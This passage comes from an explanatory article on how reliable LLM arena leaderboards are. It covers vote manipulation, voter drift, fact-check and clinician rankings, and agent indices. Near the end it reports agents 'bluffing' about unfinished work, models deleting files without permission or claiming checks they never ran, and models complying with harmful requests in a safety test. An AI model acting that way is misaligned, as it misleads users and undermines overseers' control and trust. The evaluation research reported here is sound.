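MT-bench's ranking was the most stable. The researchers suggest this is probably because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert human judges. However, it compares only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been further apart than the leaders in other rankings. Rankings can also be fragile without careless voting. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed which NBA team came first.

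### Deleting, reversing and adding votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversed or added votes. With the same 57,477 votes, they changed the leader by either reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. Reversing a vote is the most efficient because it removes a win from one model and adds one to the other. On MT-bench, 46 reversals had the same effect as 92 deletions.

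These counts are upper limits on the number of votes that must be deleted. The MIT and IBM team found two deletions sufficient where Oyarhoseini and colleagues used five. For WebDev Arena, the MIT and IBM team used 18 and Oyarhoseini and colleagues used 179. Differences in how the two teams searched or handled ties could explain the gap.

Thirty random vote changes hardly altered the order of the models, whereas 30 carefully chosen vote reversals swapped the order of about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs. Losing a few votes through a technical fault should therefore have little effect on an arena's rankings.

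Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted how many votes they had to change to produce a clear reversal, in which a model's entire confidence interval lies above that of the model previously ranked just ahead of it. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the ranks alone. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Chatbot Arena data, it took 19 deletions instead of two. Waiting for intervals to separate makes readers much less likely to be misled by a few odd votes, but does not protect them as well against a determined manipulator.

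The same method can choose useful new battles. Twelve votes added this way narrowed a model's confidence interval by 0.37% on average, compared with 0.32% under Chatbot Arena's adaptive pairing rule and 0.02% with random pairs. The existing rule therefore already provides most of the available gain.

Removing a whole model has broader effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every battle involving the most influential model, about 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. They compare this to retiring a model, but Arena keeps a retired model's past votes, so a retirement shouldn't cause such a sudden change.

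More votes make the order of two models more stable if the models really differ. Erasing a 7-point gap by deleting the lower-ranked model's losses takes about 2% of that model's votes, which is 20 votes out of 1,000 but 2,000 out of 100,000. A few strange votes can therefore matter for a new model, which starts with few votes, but not for one with many. If two models are equally good, their order depends on chance however many people vote.

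### Coordinated voting

People who can recognise a model's answers could raise its rank by voting for it every time. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with Chatbot Arena's developers, simulated this with past votes. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than about 1,000 votes, and moving a low-ranked model took even fewer. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that adding hundreds of votes to a history of 1.7 million could improve a model's rank. Both studies were done offline, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no real attempts.

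Every defence has a cost for honest users:

- Requiring a login makes extra accounts more expensive, but people may ask and vote differently once they are no longer anonymous.
- Limiting activity per account forces a manipulator to open more accounts. A limit set at the median user's activity would also restrict half of the honest users.
- Tests that tell people from bots take up every voter's time.
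- Adding random noise to the published ratings helps to catch manipulators who copy the public ranking to look like ordinary voters, but it makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

None of these defences would stop an organisation that could pay many real people to vote. Honest votes dilute false ones, so the number of false votes needed to shift a model's rating is roughly proportional to the number of votes it already has. New models are the least protected because they have the fewest votes.

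### When groups of users disagree

Suppose two equally large groups of users compare models A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, and the second ranks them C, B, A.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 20% | A wins 40% |
| B against C | B wins 80% | B wins 40% | B wins 60% |
| A against C | A wins 90% | A wins 10% | A wins 50% |

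B wins 60% of its battles against each rival, so it ranks first, with A and C tied 70 points behind. But neither group likes B best. The ranking is a correct average, and B may be the right choice for someone who needs one model for both groups, but each voter would be better served by their own group's favorite.

The result also depends on the mix of users. If the first group grew to more than three quarters of the voters, A would overtake B even if neither the models nor anyone's taste changed. Collecting more votes from the same mix would only make the average more precise.

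### Differences by language and task

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyzed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They grouped the votes by language, language family, type of task, and combination of language and task, then fitted a separate ranking for each group with at least 50 votes.

Language made the biggest difference to the rankings. For each of the top five models overall, rank within a language family differed from overall rank by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok-4 was third overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Ratings were also much further apart within language groups than in the overall ranking. Splitting the votes by task alone, or by the hour of the vote, made far less difference.

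The paper's finding that 72% of decisive votes cancel out is weaker evidence of differing tastes than it sounds. Two votes cancel out when one favors A over B and the other favors B over A. The same share would cancel out if everyone had the same tastes and the better model in each pair won 64% of the time.

The paper also gives the top model on Arena's website a 53% chance of beating the 50th, which was 50 points behind. But a 50-point gap on Arena's scale corresponds to a 57% win rate. In the paper's own ranking of 52 models, first and 50th place are 268 points apart, which corresponds to an 82% win rate on the same scale.

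The small groups are a bigger problem, because fifty votes can't reliably rank 52 models and a few results can push ratings far apart. Moondra and colleagues also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they used to fit it, which makes the fit look better than it is. Fitting each ranking on some of a group's votes and testing it on the rest would show how much of the difference between languages is real.

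One proposal is to replace the overall ranking with a small set of rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. With that threshold at 65%, the overall ranking covers 21% of votes, while a set of five covers more than 96%. One set that covers at least 95% contains rankings for Thai prompts, creative requests in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian.

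The coverage of the five rankings doesn't show that users fall into five types, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the rankings predicts it, and nobody has to say in advance which one. A ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between models that the ranking places far enough apart. Rankings from small groups make extreme predictions, so one of five will often be right by chance. A set of rankings is useful only if people can tell which one applies to them, as they can with separate rankings for each language.

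Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, suggest choosing a mix of models instead of a single winner. A service picks a model at random, with probabilities chosen so that the mix performs as well as possible in the group where it does worst. They divided Arena votes into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model on average but did less well in some languages. A mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 gave the worst-served group a better result. Such a mix is more useful to a company that serves many users than to one person choosing a model.

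The top few models in a ranking may not serve all large groups of users well. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulated users based on the rankings in Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. The top five models in the ordinary ranking could fail a stability test meant to protect large groups of users, while two alternative ranking methods passed. The ordinary ranking also passed when simulated users within a category differed widely, because no large group then shared the same preferences.

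### Differences by age

Arena has little information about its voters, so its data can't show how much age or politics affects their votes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. They balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models before judging them.

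Rankings varied more by age than by political or ethnic group. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. All the groups had broadly similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the larger figure for age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups.

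These differences are smaller than those between languages in Moondra and colleagues' data, partly because Petrova and colleagues estimated all the groups together, which pulls uncertain group results towards the overall average. This is safer than fitting a separate ranking to 50 votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro still came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, so a clear leader can stay first with a different audience even when the ranks below it change.

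### A Chinese-language arena

FlagEval-Arena, run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, shows how an arena's users can affect the mix of prompts it receives. It opened in September 2024, and its operators promoted it on Chinese social media to reach people outside the technical community. In *FlagEval-Arena*, Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) labelled about 2,000 of the arena's text prompts by hand. About 68% were requests for information, 13% for writing and only 8% for help with programming.

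Some of the strongest models in English, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 series, were not in the top group in the March 2025 rankings. This probably has more to do with language than with this site's visitors, because Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in LMArena's ranking for Chinese prompts. Visitors also strongly preferred models that answered quickly, so the operators gave slow reasoning models a separate mode.

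Only 15% of FlagEval-Arena's votes ended without a winner, compared with 36% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to its voting buttons, which let users call an answer either "better" or "much better". The MIT and IBM researchers had similarly recommended asking voters how confident they were, to make rankings less fragile. But in a preliminary analysis of FlagEval-Arena's votes, ignoring the strength of preference did not notably change the ranking.

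A large arena could publish more rankings for particular groups, but each would need enough votes. If a model has 5,000 votes and 2% of them come from Thai prompts, its Thai rating depends on 100 votes and has a margin of error of about 70 points. More votes would make that rating useful, but they would not remove the difference between Thai and English users.

### Voters became harder to please

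If people start rejecting a model's answers more often, either the model or the people have changed. To rule out changes in the models, Chen and colleagues studied only dated versions, such as the GPT-4 release of 14 March 2023, and open models with fixed weights. Chatbot Arena collected 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

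The share rose by 1.30 points a month even for easy English prompts, so harder questions alone don't explain the trend. After adjustment for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, and for follow-up messages, the increase was 1.57 points a month. The share also rose by 1.16 points a month among models whose answers had stayed about the same length, which suggests that the trend didn't come only from companies changing how they ran their models, for example by shortening answers. Changes to the website didn't account for the trend either.

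The best evidence that standards rose comes from following the same voters, identified by network address. Among those seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers became stricter too, as the chance that a person's first vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points with each month of arrival. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle didn't make a voter harsher, so the change seems to have built up gradually. Voters may have come to expect more or become better at noticing errors, but it isn't possible to tell which from the votes.

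The models on the site improved so much that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% to 20.6% over the same period, because users' standards rose as the models improved.

### Comparing ratings across years

Users' choices between two answers were more stable than their judgments of whether both were bad. For the same pair of models, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The estimate is consistent with a change of up to 1.9 percentage points in either direction over seven months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A top model's lead over an older one can therefore still be informative a few months later, even if users now dislike both.

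Rising standards can still affect ratings if the calculation counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes. If 65% of votes are decisive, its lead is about 76 points. If voters become stricter and only 50% are decisive, its lead shrinks to about 58, although the models are the same and the stronger one still wins two thirds of decisive votes. Leaving out votes without a winner would avoid this.

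Comparisons over several years require more caution, because two models that were never compared directly can be linked only through a chain of other models. Preferences were stable in 2024, which supports such chains over a few months. But the data cover only May 2023 to August 2024, and in the first months the stronger model's share of votes fell by as much as nine points, though on few votes. A flat average can also hide pairs whose results moved in opposite directions.

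Voters' standards rise over time, and collecting more votes wouldn't stop this, but an arena could measure the change by keeping some old models in use. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 fixed models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in standards from battles between other models, then subtracted it from that model's results. After this correction, the average increase in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. However, an arena would have to keep including outdated models in battles, even as users increasingly reject their answers.

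## What votes say about accuracy, safety and usefulness

Suppose someone asks two models whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. One answer is short and reassuring. The other warns that the combination can harm the kidneys and suggests asking a pharmacist. Her vote records which answer she preferred, but it doesn't separately record whether either answer was accurate, safe or useful.

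| Question | How she could find out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer does she prefer? | Read both | A minute or two |
| Is it right? | Look up both medicines in a reliable reference | Several minutes |
| Is it safe for her? | Ask a pharmacist who knows her medical history | Hours |
| Did it help? | See whether the pain went away without side effects | Days |

Arena users vote after the first step. The resulting ranking reflects accuracy, safety or usefulness only to the extent that people's preferences correlate with those qualities.

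### What a voter can check

Checking two answers takes much longer than reading them. At 240 words a minute, a voter can read two answers of 200 words each, the average length in the 2024 Chatbot Arena data, in less than two minutes. Two typical compar:IA answers take about four minutes. Arena extracted factual claims from about 130,000 text battles and found an average of five per response. At one minute per claim, a voter would need ten minutes to check two responses.

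Someone reading an answer quickly can tell whether it follows the instructions, makes sense and has the right tone. They will notice a factual error only if they already know the subject, and people often ask a question because they don't know the subject.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation to AI developers and so has a commercial interest, argues that Arena's voters skim the answers and reward whatever looks impressive. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches). In another, voters preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

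The examples show that answers with errors can win votes, but the 52% figure is poor evidence of how often this happens. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them or whether the judges knew the original result. If every judgement named a winner, random picks would disagree with the voters half the time, so Surge's result would mean that the votes were no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 expert check, in which the crowd clearly separated strong models from weak ones. A high rate of disagreement would be less surprising if Surge's sample contained many close pairs or if its judges could call a tie.

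### Adding fact checks to the ranking

Arena's closest answer to this criticism came in July 2026, in an announcement that doesn't mention Surge. Arena accepted that votes may miss factual errors and introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact checks. It works as follows:

1. Arena samples battles and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web.
2. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with known answers.
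3. The response with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.
4. A single Bradley-Terry calculation fits the ratings to the votes and the factual comparisons together.

Apart from a small term that keeps the ratings stable, the calculation minimises:

total penalty = (1 − *w*) × penalty from votes + *w* × penalty from fact checks

The default weight, *w*, is 25%. At 0% the ranking uses only votes, and at 100% it uses only fact checks.

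Arena found that 87% of the claims in text battles were true. If a response makes five claims and each has an independent 13% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 50%. Errors probably cluster in certain responses, so the real share of responses with an error is likely lower, but voters will still see false claims regularly.

Across models, preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the top models lost points as the weight on fact checks increased. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models generally gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's stayed level or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. These results support the milder part of Surge's criticism, that a high rank is a poor guide to accuracy, but they don't show that voters generally prefer false answers.

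The fact checks give every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong publication date. Adding easy facts also raises a response's average accuracy without correcting its errors. A response with one true and one false claim is 50% accurate, but adding eight obvious truths raises that to 90%. Arena doesn't penalise a response for making no claims, so it relies on the votes to mark down evasive answers.

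### When the voters are clinicians

Expert voters should notice more errors than the public. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, researchers at EPFL in Lausanne tested whether clinicians' preferences are a good guide to safety. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on anonymous answers from 13 models. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short questions to detailed descriptions of patients.

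The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A score of −2 meant a dangerous or seriously misleading answer, and −1 meant one with notable problems. The researchers counted both scores as failures. They focused on harmlessness (no dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (including agreement with current guidelines).

| Place by preference | Model | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
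|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-oss-120b | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The clinicians' favourite model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, while the second-least preferred had one of the lowest. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference rank and harmlessness failures. Since first place is rank 1, this would mean the preferred models failed more often.

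But the paper's own table doesn't support a negative link between preference and safety. Across the 12 models it lists, the correlation between preference strength and failure rate is about −0.06 for harmlessness and −0.17 for accuracy. With so few models, neither is distinguishable from zero. The models were also tested on different cases. Only those that could read images were given electrocardiograms (ECGs), on which GPT-4o failed 53.3% of the time. These differences could hide a real link between preference and safety.

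#### Comparing votes with the same clinician's scores

Individual votes give a fairer comparison, because the same clinician scored both answers to the same question. The paper has 5,168 such comparisons.

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal scores | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians preferred the safer answer about 93% of the time, and when the accuracy scores differed, they preferred the more accurate one about 97% of the time. These rates are much better than the paper's title suggests, although people may score an answer higher because they have chosen it.

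A model can be popular but unsafe because a vote only compares two answers. One answer can win even if both contain a dangerous error, and when both are equally safe, the clinician has to choose on other grounds. In 19.8% of votes, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria.

The researchers also tested which differences between answers best predicted the votes, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than chance. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.59, and all the features together reached 0.73. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere did almost nothing to predict the votes. The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but completeness matters for safety if the missing part is a warning sign, so their higher score doesn't show that presentation counted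 for more than substance.

#### Long answers and difficult specialties

Winning answers were systematically longer, but longer answers failed about twice as often. Their accuracy failure rate was 49.6%, compared with 24.1% for shorter ones, and the harmlessness failure rates were similar. Length may not cause these failures, since difficult cases probably receive longer answers. The harmlessness failure rates in this analysis are higher than those of any model in the main table, which suggests that the researchers counted failures differently. The difference between longer and shorter answers is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

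The correlation between models' preference strength and accuracy was 0.62 among shorter answers and 0.01 among longer ones. This is consistent with clinicians checking short answers more thoroughly, but it could also reflect the harder cases.

An overall ranking also doesn't show where failures occur. On ECGs, 89.9% of responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. The researchers propose an adjusted ranking that reverses a vote whenever the clinician gave the losing answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. This changed the rank of several models, but it can't correct a vote between two equally dangerous answers. They also recommend publishing the failure rates beside the ranking, which would address that problem.

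### What only votes can measure

The user's opinion is most of what matters for many of the open-ended requests that fixed tests leave out, such as an apology to a neighbour or a funny name for a boat.

User satisfaction matters even when a question has a right answer. A correct explanation is of little use if the reader can't follow it, and a model that refused every question would make no false claims but would not be useful. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public needs to know whether people will like using it as well as whether its answers are true.

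Votes are also somewhat related to ability. The compar:IA ranking and the ranking by Huang and colleagues both correlated positively with benchmarks. Replacing people with LLM judges would introduce other biases. In September 2026, Arena (2026) reported that LLM judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did.

Preference is a bad measure of safety when the user wants something harmful. A person who asks for a convincing phishing email will probably prefer a model that writes it to one that refuses, even if they vote sincerely.

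### Judging answers and using them

Critics of arenas often suspect that people judge answers differently when they need them for work. Arena's battles inside ordinary chats partly test this, because the voters are in the middle of a task.

Their longer, harder requests show that the purpose of a visit affects what people ask. There is less evidence that it makes them judge more carefully, and their bias towards the answer on the left may mean that some don't. When Arena began adding the earlier votes to its rankings, it expected scores to shift only slightly. That suggests these votes did not differ dramatically from those in ordinary battles, but they were added to a much larger number of existing ones, which would dilute any difference.

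A better test would show the same conversations and answers to ordinary visitors. If they chose differently from the people who had needed the answers, the difference would come from the voters' situation rather than from the requests.

### Letting voters see the code run

Voters may be able to tell whether a program works by using it, even if they can't tell from reading the code. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena that runs both models' code before the vote. Users can click through a website, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. The site shows the results only when both are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage from appearing first.

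Over five months, the arena collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models. The ranking uses 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which code had run. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest, followed closely by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order was similar when Zhuo and colleagues compared only programs in the same language or only programs that ran in the same environment.

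Those checks don't show whether running the code changed the ranking, because all three versions used votes from people who could run it. Most LLM judges predicted the human votes better when they received the results of running the code, such as screenshots, as well as the code itself, which is indirect evidence that the results affected individual choices. To measure the effect on the ranking, an arena could randomly show some voters only the code and let others run it.

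Running a program reveals a broken button or a game that won't start, but not a security hole or an error that occurs only with data the voter didn't try. An attractive page may also impress a voter, much as bold type can in a text answer.

### Letting voters see a full analysis

Voters in *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had even more material to judge. Users upload their own data and describe the analysis they need. Two models then each write and run code to produce a report with charts, tables and conclusions. The arena collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

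These users had real data and often a real purpose, but they also had far more to check. An analysis took 12 minutes to run on average, and the reports averaged about 13 pages and 3,189 words. Reading two reports would take nearly half an hour, not counting any time spent checking code.

Users gave reasons for 1,751 of their votes. Of these votes, 61% cited completeness, 48% accuracy, 32% better charts and 11% speed. The report with more words won 68.3% of the time. However, after Sun and colleagues adjusted for the models and eight other features, word count no longer had a clear effect, while the number of charts did. A report one standard deviation ahead on charts had 68% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 90 rating points, and one equally far ahead on tables had 58% higher odds.

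More charts may make an analysis easier to understand, or they may just make it look thorough. To investigate, Sun and colleagues had three LLM judges assess 500 of the pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

In one example, a user preferred a report with stronger charts, but the judges preferred the other report. Two of them noted that it correctly treated a statistically insignificant result as inconclusive rather than as proof of no difference. Few users without statistical training would spot that mistake, even in an analysis of their own data.

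However, the comparison favours the judges, because they decided which report was more correct. With only 37 cases, the users' 40.5% is also compatible with an even split. There is no sign that users favoured correctness over better charts, but there is too little evidence to conclude that they favoured charts.

Rankings based on the judges' choices differed considerably from the human ranking, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.64. Replacing the voters therefore changes the order of the models. The comparison doesn't show how the same voters would rank the models if they saw less of each analysis, so neither BigCodeArena nor DSArena establishes whether extra evidence changes a human ranking.

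### Harder questions

Arena Expert is a separate ranking that uses only expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total. Everyday requests are less useful for comparing two strong models because both may answer well. In December 2025, Arena described Arena Expert as a good way to tell leading models apart and used it to compare models with and without extended reasoning.

People who ask expert questions aren't always experts. A patient may ask about an unusual drug interaction, for example, and be less able than a doctor to judge the answer. Expert prompts are also a small share of the total, so they receive fewer votes. A model with 10,000 votes would have about 550 on expert prompts, with a margin of error of about 30 points, wider than the gap between first and tenth place in the main text ranking.

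### Measuring how a task went

For agents, Arena uses reactions and events during a session instead of choices between two answers. When Arena introduced its agent ranking in June 2026, it used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user had pointed it out
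- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so no model gains an unfair advantage from getting easier tasks. It then compares each model's results with the average across models. If users marked 70% of one model's tasks as successes and the average was 62%, that model's estimated effect would be 8 percentage points. Arena calculates an effect for each signal and averages the effects.

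This addresses the gap between liking an answer and using it. Someone who has worked with an agent for an hour knows more about its usefulness than someone who has only read two replies. But the first three signals still depend on the user's reactions. Arena noticed that agents sometimes presented incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A user who misses this may approve the work and thank the agent.

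The last two signals depend less on taste, but have their own problems. The recovery signal originally covered only sessions in which a command had failed, so an agent that made no mistakes received no credit. In October, Arena began counting failures per command and using an LLM judge to identify them, which shifted many models' scores. In September, it had already changed the corrections signal because agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score well by fixing them.

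By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led by 107 points. Gemini 4 Carbon (High), which led the text ranking on the same day, came seventh. First place in conversation therefore doesn't imply first place in coding. This doesn't show that text voters were wrong about Carbon, because the two rankings differ in tasks, competing models and method.

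The best model also depends on what counts as useful. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2. The median coding task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $2.17 with Carbon. Arena publishes cost alongside the index but doesn't deduct points for it.

### Predicting votes with a model

Arena introduced AutoEval in July 2026 to score new models without waiting for people to vote on them. It trained a reward model on millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. The new model answers prompts from real battles, and the reward model compares its answers with those of other models. Arena then combines these predicted votes with human votes on the other models and calculates a score in less than an hour. It labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

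To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at more than 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval put them in the right order over 90% of the time. That is enough to tell a strong new model from a mediocre one, but it is less helpful at the top of the text ranking, where first and second place were less than 10 points apart in November.

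If people overlook false claims or favour padded answers when they vote, AutoEval's reward model will also score those answers too highly, provided it predicts votes well. The model can also become outdated as voters' standards change, so Arena has to keep training it on recent votes.

Fast scores could also make it easier to tune models for the arena. Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation. A developer who tested many variants this way would tend to choose one that the reward model overrates. Human votes would later correct that error, but they would not correct for a preference that voters share with the reward model.

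### Failures that users miss

In October 2026, Arena launched the Alignment Index, which measures failures that a satisfied user may never notice. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

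This addresses the bluffing problem better than approval buttons do, because an agent shouldn't score well just for convincing the user. The results still depend on what Arena's users ask agents to do. A model that behaves well when building a website may behave differently with access to a company's accounts, or when the user asks for something dangerous.

In December 2026, Arena separately tested how models handle dangerous requests. ifeng's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models in an environment with no internet access, and other AI models judged whether the tested models had helped.

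On average, the models complied in about 15% of attempts. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts at each request, the average model complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests, and MiniMax's model did so with 68.3%.

In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action. A voter who saw only the final message could mistake some of these cases for safe behaviour. When a model began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began with a written reply.

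The test uses real requests from Arena's users but not their preferences, so a model can't gain by pleasing someone who wants help with fraud. It still relies on AI judges, and no person was there to rephrase a request after a refusal. The first ranking also leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test in the same way.
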